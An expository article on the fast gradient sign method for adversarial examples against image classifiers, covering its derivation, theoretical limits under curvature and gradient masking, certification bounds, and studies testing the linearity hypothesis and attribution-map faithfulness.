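# The fast gradient sign method as a test of neural network robustness and of explanations

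## Background: networks, gradients and explanations

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input to a neural network, usually an image, to make the network misclassify it. It adds or subtracts the same small amount at every pixel, using the network's gradient to choose which. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method as a replacement for a much slower search.

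FGSM belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defenses against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, use "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand such attacks. They list known failures of vision systems, including stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs. FGSM is a laboratory attack by comparison, because it assumes an attacker who knows every parameter of the network (a "white-box" attack) and can change any pixel. Few real attackers have that much access, but a researcher testing their own network does.

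### Scores, loss and margin

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a digital image as a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number ranges from 0 to 255, and a color image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Many programs divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A grayscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels and so has 784 values. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

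An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and computes a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

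The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives a photograph of a panda a score of 8 for "panda" and 5 for the next-highest class, the margin is 3. A negative margin means the network has misclassified the input. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the top score and the predicted class changes. With only two classes, the loss equals log(1 + exp(−margin)), so raising the loss is equivalent to shrinking the margin. With a thousand classes, a change can raise the loss without shrinking the margin, because the loss depends on the scores of all the wrong classes and the margin depends only on the highest of them. The change that raises the loss fastest is therefore not always the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

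### The gradient of the input and the gradient of the weights

A gradient lists how fast one quantity changes as each of many others changes slightly. Backpropagation computes a network's gradients by starting at the output and applying the chain rule layer by layer toward the input. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The training program changes the weights to lower the loss, while the images stay fixed. FGSM instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels, which the attacker changes to raise the loss. Inkawhich (2018) introduces the method through this contrast in *Adversarial Example Generation*, the official tutorial for the PyTorch programming library.

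The input gradient had a use in explanation before it had one in FGSM. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it to find out which pixels mattered to a prediction. They differentiated the score of one class, where FGSM differentiates the loss, and for cross-entropy the two have a simple relation:

∇J = Σ p(c) ∇S(c) − ∇S(y)

Here J is the loss, S(c) and p(c) are the score and probability of class c, and y is the correct class. The loss gradient is the probability-weighted average of all the score gradients, minus the score gradient of the correct class. An attack and an explanation can therefore start from nearly the same calculation, which is a large part of why researchers thought of using one to test the other.

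### Adversarial examples before FGSM

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They had expected a network that does well on new photographs to tolerate tiny changes to them, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. For every network and image they tested, they found a barely visible change that produced an error. In one demonstration, they altered varied photographs until AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labeled every one an ostrich.

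Random noise harms accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do, because the damage depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 percent.

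To find a good direction, Szegedy and colleagues posed an optimization problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r of smallest Euclidean length such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimized a weighted sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalizes large perturbations and the second penalizes any answer other than l. L-BFGS, an optimizer that improves a solution over many rounds and uses earlier gradients to estimate curvature, minimized this objective. An outer search repeated the minimization with different values of the constant c. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this search as a way to find the constant that yields an adversarial example at minimum distance. A single adversarial image therefore required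 several complete optimizations, each with many passes through the network.

The slow search for adversarial examples was acceptable for a few demonstrations, but it was a serious obstacle to adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the ordinary training images in the hope of making the network more robust. Because the weights change throughout training, old adversarial examples become outdated and the procedure needs a constant supply of new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that the slow search had made this impractical, and they wanted a method fast enough to run inside the training loop.

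### One signed step

Goodfellow and colleagues measured a perturbation by its max norm, the size of its largest change to any pixel, rather than by its Euclidean length. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit shift by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the max norm is 0.25 and the Euclidean length is 7. If a single pixel changes from black to white, both measures equal 1. A small limit on the max norm therefore rules out a conspicuous change to any one pixel but allows a small change to all of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the limit by arguing that a classifier's output should not change because of differences too small for the image format to record.

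Within a max-norm limit of epsilon (ε), FGSM computes the altered image x′ as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and ∇ₓ J for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. In practice the calculation runs as follows.

1. Forward pass: the network processes the image, and the program computes the loss from the scores and the correct label.
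2. Backward pass: backpropagation carries the gradient all the way to the pixels, giving one number for each input value.
3. Sign: the program replaces each of these numbers by +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. (An exact zero stays zero, and that input value does not change.)
4. Scaling: it multiplies the signs by epsilon and adds the result to the image.
5. Clipping: it pulls any value that has left the valid range back to the nearest end. The published formula omits this step, but Inkawhich's code includes it.

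If three pixels have values of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.95, their gradients are 0.02, −3.1 and 0.0004, and epsilon is 0.1, their new values are 0.60, 0.20 and 1.05, and clipping reduces the last to 1. The second pixel's gradient is thousands of times larger in magnitude than the third's, but before clipping both pixels move by the same distance. Under a max-norm limit, every pixel can move by the full epsilon, because changing one doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other perturbation within the limit could raise it further. Networks are only roughly linear over short distances, so the step only approximates the perturbation that raises the loss most. Computing it requires "one call to back-propagation" (*Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016).

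The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that the network correctly labeled a panda and applied FGSM with an epsilon of 0.007. The network then labeled it a gibbon, although the picture looked unchanged to a human eye. How large a change an epsilon represents depends on the input scale. On GoogLeNet's scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step is 1/255, or roughly 0.004, so 0.007 would be nearly two steps.

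The panda example shows that such errors exist, but not how common they are. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, cite later measurements on ImageNet in which the error rate under FGSM was around 63 to 69 percent for epsilons from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. This rate is high, but it varies surprisingly little over a sixteenfold increase in epsilon, so a single large step evidently does not make full use of the perturbation that epsilon allows.

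Accuracy falls much more steeply with epsilon on a small MNIST network. Inkawhich's tutorial network classifies 99.1 percent of the unaltered test digits correctly, but its accuracy drops to 87.4 percent with epsilon at 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, 48.6 percent at 0.2 and 14.1 percent at 0.3. By 0.3 the perturbation is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. The network takes standardized pixels, computed by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081, so the code has to convert them back to the 0-to-1 scale before it adds epsilon. Adding 0.1 directly to the standardized values would test a perturbation of only about 0.03 on that scale.

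Accuracies like these are upper bounds on robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Another perturbation of the same size may succeed where the single step failed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for such a perturbation by taking many small signed gradient steps and returning to the allowed region after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted this multi-step attack as its main tool.

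### Attribution maps

An attribution map explains a single prediction by giving each pixel or region of the image a score for its importance to the result. It usually appears as a heat map over the image. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute these maps, and five recur in work with FGSM.

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues takes the gradient of a class score with respect to the image and keeps, for each pixel, the largest absolute value among the three color channels. High values mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score the most. Such maps tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) smooths them by averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well, and beyond 50 copies the map hardly changed. According to the textbook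 *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the averaged map describes the network's behavior at the original image slightly less precisely.

Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), addresses a different weakness of gradient maps. The paper gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map gives the input no importance, although the output of 1 is due entirely to the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is one half and the difference is 2, which gives the correct total of 1. In general,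 the attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), scores regions of an image. It uses the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. These maps are small grids showing where in the image the network has detected various patterns. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive part. For VGG and AlexNet, the result is a coarse map of 14 by 14 cells. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), does not use gradients. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, grays out random selections of them and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple linear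 model to the results and uses the model's coefficients as the patches' scores.

These methods can disagree about the same image, and it is hard to tell which to believe. The goal is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network used to reach its decision. A map that highlights the panda's face looks convincing, but the network may have relied on the bamboo. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare their maps against, so they judged them largely by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues considered several numerical tests and concluded that none could distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved network, or from artifacts created by altering the image.

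FGSM is useful here because it changes the decision in a known way. It changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so the size of the change does not single out any part of the image. The effects on the loss differ greatly, however. For a small epsilon, the change at each pixel raises the loss by about epsilon times the absolute value of the gradient there, and a minority of pixels may account for most of the increase. A good explanation of the decision should give some indication of which pixels those are. A plain gradient map will partly agree with these pixel effects by construction, since the map and the attack come from almost the same gradient. LIME computes its scores without that gradient, so agreement would be more informative.

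Researchers use FGSM to test whether a network withstands the attack and whether an explanation of the network's decision identifies the features through which the attack works. Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting networks, now supports both uses, offering FGSM and PGD for studying a model's vulnerabilities and its decision boundary.

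## What one signed gradient step can show in theory

### Linear scores

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. For such a classifier FGSM is a complete robustness test, and the proof is short. A perturbation δ changes the score by

w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under a max-norm limit of ε, each δᵢ can independently take any value from −ε to ε. Input i therefore adds at most ε|wᵢ|, which happens when δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). Choosing every δᵢ this way gives the vector ε · sign(w), which produces the largest possible total change, ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ (the L1 norm) is the sum of the absolute weights.

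Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, every weight has a size of 0.02, and ε is 0.05. Each input can move the score by 0.001, so the signed step moves it by 1.0. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The expected change is zero and the standard deviation is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Both perturbations change every input by 0.05, but the signed step has about 32 times the effect, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The same cancellation explains why random noise did much less harm than adversarial perturbations in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

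If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the signed step changes its score by εmn. This change grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear model with enough inputs will therefore have adversarial examples, and that deep networks have them because they behave too much like linear models.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the change relative to the score stays the same. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 percent. Making them misclassify 99 percent of the digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for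 the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having about 50 times as many inputs hardly helped the attacker. But the added pixels only repeat information from their neighbors, so the experiment doesn't settle what happens when extra inputs carry new information.

The smallest ε that changes a linear classifier's decision is |score| / ‖w‖₁, so a high-dimensional classifier is fragile only if its scores are small compared with the sum of its absolute weights. Tanay and Griffin built a case where they are not. Their images were 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. The trained classifier ignored the noise and gave roughly equal weight to every pixel on the right. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half gray, and a person would also place that image halfway between the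 classes. The signed step is still the worst perturbation of its size, but a small one doesn't change the classifier's decision.

### Logistic regression and the L1 penalty

Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))). The gradient of this loss with respect to the image is a positive number times −yw, so its sign is −y · sign(w) and FGSM gives the exact worst case. This remains true after clipping to the valid pixel range, because each pixel still moves as far as it can in the direction that increases the loss.

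Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. With ε at 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the error rate rose to 99 percent. The attack is exact for this model, so the remaining 1 percent is the model's robust accuracy at that ε, not just an upper bound. The perturbation is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues thought people would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7, but Tanay and Griffin noticed that the weights that determine it look much like the average 3 minus the average 7.

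Because the worst case has a formula, a training program can minimize the worst-case loss directly, without generating any adversarial images:

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

(The published version puts y in front of the whole expression inside exp, which is correct only for the class labeled +1.) This resembles a standard technique called L1 regularization, which discourages large weights by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

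log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))) + λ‖w‖₁

L1 regularization adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, so the pressure to shrink the weights is always λ, however well the model fits the data. The adversarial objective instead subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss, so the pressure depends on the margin. If ε‖w‖₁ is 1, an image with a margin of 1 contributes a pressure of 0.5ε, and one with a margin of 6 contributes about 0.007ε. The penalty fades once the model classifies its training images with large margins. If the model can't fit the data well, the penalty stays and makes the fit worse.

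L1 regularization also overestimates the attacker's power when there are more than two classes. It treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, but a single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect in a deep network trained on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε at 0.25, but with an L1 penalty on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 kept the network's training error above 5 percent. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but brought no benefit.

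FGSM is no longer exact with three or more classes, even if every score is linear, because the loss depends on all the wrong classes at once. To find the worst case, the attacker has to take a separate signed step toward each wrong class, using the gradient of that class's score minus the correct class's score.

### Curvature

The loss of a deep network is not linear in the image, but near any point where it is smooth it has the expansion

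J(x + δ) = J(x) + ∇J · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. FGSM chooses the δ that maximizes the linear term and ignores the curvature term. Doubling ε doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term, so the approximation is best for small steps. How far real networks stay close to linear has to be measured.

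Because of curvature, a single signed gradient step can miss an adversarial example that lies on its path. Suppose that when an image moves a distance t in the signed direction, its margin is 0.08 − t + 2.5t².

| Distance t | Margin predicted by the gradient | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | −0.22 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | −0.32 | 0.08 |

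With ε at 0.4, FGSM checks only the image in the last row. The margin there is 0.08, the same as at the start, so the image counts as robust. But the network misclassifies every image on the path between distances of about 0.11 and 0.29, all of which are within the limit. An attacker who used a smaller ε of 0.2 would have succeeded. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore rise as ε grows, although true robust accuracy cannot, since a larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation. Trying several step lengths along the same line would reveal the misclassification in this example, but it would miss adversarial examples off that line.

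Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The scores of such a network are made of linear pieces, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that a zero Hessian describes the scores only very close to a point, so it is of little use for understanding an attack, which may cross many pieces. They estimate curvature by comparing the gradients at two points a finite distance apart.

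### Vanishing gradients and lost magnitudes

FGSM can also fail because of rounding. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, every entry in this gradient is tiny. FGSM keeps only the signs, so tiny entries don't weaken the attack unless the computer rounds them to exactly zero.

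*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes such a case in a network that classifies whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled bubble, the two scores were 49.2 and −48.6. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability for the first score rounds to exactly 1, and the other probability, around 3 × 10⁻⁴³, becomes 0. The gradient is then zero at every pixel, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. A similar-looking mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

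These were ordinary networks with no defense against attacks. In one of them, the gradient was zero for 179 of 1,000 unaltered bubble images. Its accuracy under FGSM rose from 72.1 percent with ε at 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale to 75.1 percent at 8/255. It was still 48 percent at 255/255, where the true robust accuracy must be zero because the attacker can turn any image into any other. *Busting the Paper Ballot* attributes such results to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attack the wrong direction or none at all. Curvature can produce the same pattern, and the two causes cannot be distinguished from these accuracy figures alone.

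The problem depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the network's decisions. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves each image's predicted class unchanged but moves the probabilities much closer to 0 and 1. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates the effect of scale on a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. At the original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

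One remedy is to differentiate the margin instead of the loss, which avoids the softmax. Croce and Hein also divide the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but first rescale the scores according to the gap between the top two, using a factor chosen to minimize the worst-case rounding error. Even when rounding doesn't turn any gradient entry into zero, it can flip the sign of a very small one, and FGSM then moves that pixel the full ε in the wrong direction.

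Taking the sign also discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. This does no harm when the loss is linear, but it can make the attack fail when the loss is curved. Suppose ε is 0.1 and ten pixels each have a loss gradient of 1 and no curvature. Another thousand pixels each have a gradient of 0.001 and a curvature of −0.4, so the loss soon starts to fall as they move. The signed step gains 1.0 from the ten strong pixels and 0.1 from the linear terms of the weak ones, but curvature subtracts 1,000 × ½ × 0.4 × 0.1², or 2.0, so the loss falls by 0.9. A step proportional to the gradient, with the same largest change of 0.1, would barely move the weak pixels and would raise the loss by about 1.0.

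The sign function is also unstable near zero. A slight change in the network's weights can move a gradient entry from just above zero to just below it, which changes that pixel's perturbation from +ε to −ε. *ZeroGrad* (2021) connects this jump with sudden failures in networks trained on FGSM examples.

### When a failed attack is evidence

A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at a given image and ε, however the attacker found the perturbation. Anyone can verify this by checking that the altered image is within ε of the original and that the network misclassifies it. A failed attack shows only that the network classifies one allowed image correctly. For an MNIST digit, the allowed region is a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners (about 10²³⁶), and FGSM tries one of them. To conclude anything about the rest of the region, a researcher needs a limit on how much the network's output can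 change between tested and untested images.

A bound on curvature is one such limit. Let m be the margin at the original image and G the L1 norm of the margin's gradient there. Let K be a bound on how fast that gradient can change: if the image moves a max-norm distance d, the gradient changes by at most Kd in L1 norm. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use a bound of this kind to derive two distances. With two classes and a max-norm limit, they are:

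- Safe radius: (−G + √(G² + 2Km)) / K. No perturbation smaller than this can change the decision.
- Attack radius: (G − √(G² − 2Km)) / K. A signed step of this size is certain to reach the decision boundary. The formula applies only if 2Km is no greater than G².

With more than two classes, we repeat the calculation for each wrong class and take the smallest result. In the earlier example, m is 0.08 and G is 1. If K is 5, which matches the curvature along the path, the safe radius is about 0.068 and the attack radius is about 0.111. Between these radii, the bound does not determine whether an attack succeeds.

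The same inequalities show when a failed attack is evidence of robustness. With two classes, the margin after a signed step is at most Kε² above the lowest margin in the allowed region. If the margin after the step is greater than Kε², no perturbation within the limit can change the classification. In the example, a step of 0.05 leaves a margin of 0.036, and Kε² is 0.0125, so the failure proves robustness at that ε. A step of 0.4 leaves a margin of 0.08, but Kε² is 0.8, so another perturbation within the limit might still succeed.

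Theorists have proved that one family of networks has low enough curvature for a single gradient step to succeed. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied untrained networks with random weights and d inputs. An input has length √d, the score and the length of the score's gradient are both around 1, and the gradient changes at a rate of only about 1/√d. A step whose length does not grow with d is therefore enough to flip the sign of the score with high probability. When d is 10,000, the input has length 100, so the step is small by comparison. Their step follows the plain gradient rather than its sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider range of networks. Bubeck and colleagues see their theorems as confirming the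 linear hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues, but the theorems do not cover trained networks.

To compute K for trained networks, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived what they believe were the first provable curvature bounds for deep networks. The bounds use Euclidean length and require smooth activation functions, so the main theorems exclude ReLU. On small MNIST networks, the method found the provably closest adversarial example for 44 percent of images when the network had two layers and 20 percent when it had four. Deep networks trained in the usual way tend to have very large bounds, and if the bound is much larger than the true curvature, the guaranteed radius shrinks to almost nothing. Singla and Feizi therefore penalized the bound during training.

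Entesari and colleagues compute the bound layer by layer, which works for larger networks and, in principle, for any norm, though their experiments also use Euclidean length. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to have low curvature, classified 56.19 percent of unaltered images correctly. For perturbations up to a Euclidean length of 36/255, they proved that its robust accuracy was between 47.16 and 49.74 percent, but they could not certify any images for a network with the same architecture and ordinary training. Max-norm guarantees are even harder to obtain, because a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε has a squared Euclidean length of 3,072ε², so a direct conversion multiplies the curvature bound by 3,072.

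Other theorems connect curvature with robustness but do not certify a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation, assuming that the loss is exactly quadratic near the image. With the gradient and the starting loss held fixed, both bounds shrink as curvature grows, so they conclude that being close to linear helps a network resist attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead blamed linearity for adversarial examples. Under these formulas both can be partly right, because the safe radius without curvature is m/G, which is small if the gradient is large, and adding curvature can only reduce it.

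Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoid the quadratic assumption. They prove that any perturbation within the limit changes the loss by at most the amount the gradient predicts for it, plus γ, the largest error of the linear approximation in the allowed region. But they estimate γ with 50 steps of PGD, which may miss the point where the error is greatest. A low estimate of γ, like a failed attack, may therefore only mean that the search was too weak.

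A bound on the slope (a Lipschitz constant) doesn't depend on curvature and also works for ReLU networks. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, the safe radius is m/L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews guarantees of this type. They can give smaller safe radii than curvature bounds, because L has to cover the steepest slope in the region, not just the slope at the image. In the example, a curvature of 5 allows the slope to reach 3 within a distance of 0.4, which gives a safe radius of only 0.027. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks built from layers with limited slopes, for which a single forward pass gives both the prediction and a guaranteed radius.

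## Measurements of networks along the gradient-sign direction

The proofs for linear classifiers apply to a deep network only to the extent that it behaves linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", whereas earlier speculation had blamed their vulnerability on extreme nonlinearity. They argued that designers make networks nearly linear on purpose, because this makes them easier to train. Designers use ReLU units and maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, and they tune networks of sigmoid units to work mostly on the nearly straight middle part of the S-shaped curve.

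### The case for the linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues counted the success of FGSM as evidence of linearity. With ε at 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a maxout network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. But a signed step can also succeed against a curved function, so success rates alone can't establish linearity.

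"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots the maxout network's ten class scores for a single image of a 4 as ε varies. The scores are visibly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong answers are stable over a wide range of values. Adversarial examples therefore fill long, unbroken stretches of the line, though the plot covers only one image and one direction. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers among the reals, rare but close to every point.

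An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and the two often assign it the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because all such networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they generated FGSM examples against a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier, whose scores are linear, and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored template.

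| How often the model chose the maxout network's wrong class | Softmax | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| Among all the maxout network's errors | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Among images that both models misclassified | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first row by the second shows that the softmax classifier erred on about 65 percent of the images that fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network on about 29 percent. Much of the gap in the first row therefore comes from the models' different error rates. The gap in the second row supports the hypothesis, because the linear softmax classifier matched the maxout network's wrong answers more often than the RBF network did. But the RBF network's 54.3 percent is still far above the one in nine expected from choosing a wrong digit at random. The RBF network also matched the softmax classifier's wrong class 53.6 percent of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took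 as a sign that it is partly linear itself. Resemblance between digits could also explain this, since any model that misreads a 4 may tend to classify it as a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes.

### Linear pieces along the FGSM line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced ExactLine, a method that computes a ReLU network's behavior at every point on a line rather than at a sample of points. Suppose the line runs from an original image to an altered one, and the input to a first-layer unit is −1 at the original and 3 at the altered image. This input changes at a constant rate along the line, so it reaches zero, and the unit turns on, one quarter of the way along. The switching points of all the first-layer units divide the line into pieces on which that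 layer is linear. ExactLine then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each piece. In the worst case the number of pieces multiplies at every layer, but most units never switch along a given line, and the computation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

If an image and its adversarial counterpart lay on the same linear piece, the line between them would not cross into another piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using FGSM images that the networks misclassified. The lines crossed many pieces, and tended to cross more per unit of distance than lines toward random perturbations of the same size. On one of the two datasets, the median ratio was 1.36 for ordinary training, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The median was 1.22 after adversarial training with PGD and 0.98 after DiffAI, a method that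 trains on computed bounds for a whole region of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the assumption behind the linearity hypothesis is false.

Their result refutes a strict version of the hypothesis, in which the image and the adversarial example share one linear piece. Goodfellow and colleagues had not claimed that much, since they described the scores as piecewise linear themselves. A function can have a thousand pieces and still be almost straight, for example if its slope alternates between 0.99 and 1.01. Sotoudeh and Thakur's absolute counts, which come from longer lines, show how redundant the pieces can be. Between a black image and a CIFAR-10 photograph, the smallest of three networks had about 2,600 pieces on average and the largest about 14,100. Yet about 137 evenly spaced gradients in the smallest network, and 269 in the largest, were enough to bring an Integrated Gradients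 map within 5 percent of its exact value. (These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000.)

Sotoudeh and Thakur anticipated this objection and tested a looser version, in which the gradient only has to stay roughly constant. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece of the FGSM line, and the average error exceeded 250 percent. This is stronger evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't decisive, because FGSM's success depends on the slope along the line rather than on each entry of the gradient. Suppose 1,000 input values each have a gradient of 0.01 or −0.01 at the original image, so the slope in the signed direction is 10. If every entry changes by 0.025 along the line, up or down at random, each is off by 250 percent, but the changes mostly cancel and the slope typically shifts by only about 0.8. In real networks the changes may not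 be random. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to compare the predicted and actual change in the margin along the line.

Two other observations count against linearity as the main cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that linearity does not easily explain why attacks with many small steps work better than a single step. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments, networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones. If linearity made networks vulnerable, robust training should have made them less linear, with more pieces.

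### The boundary in many directions

Measurements along a single line reveal little about the rest of the space around an image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer to look for the closest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions, and found that it grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. This supports the claim of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. The measurements leave out boundary points beyond the valid pixel range, which for the ordinary network could exclude more than half of the sampled directions.

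A nonlinear network can also have broad regions, however, and the curvature measurements fit the hypothesis less well. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more curved in adversarial directions than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured Euclidean distance and did not use FGSM, but like Sotoudeh and Thakur, they found that networks are less linear in adversarial directions and that robust training makes them more linear.

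### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the position of a network's decision boundary. Natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than image space. A boundary can separate the classes correctly where it crosses this surface and still tilt so far toward it that it passes close to the images on both sides.

Suppose each natural image has only two values, u and v. One class has u = −1, the other has u = 1, and v is always 0. A classifier with the score u and one with the score u + 10v give every natural image the same label. An attacker has to change u by 1 to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second by changing both values by 1/11, or about 0.09. We cannot detect this difference by measuring accuracy on natural images, because v does not vary among them.

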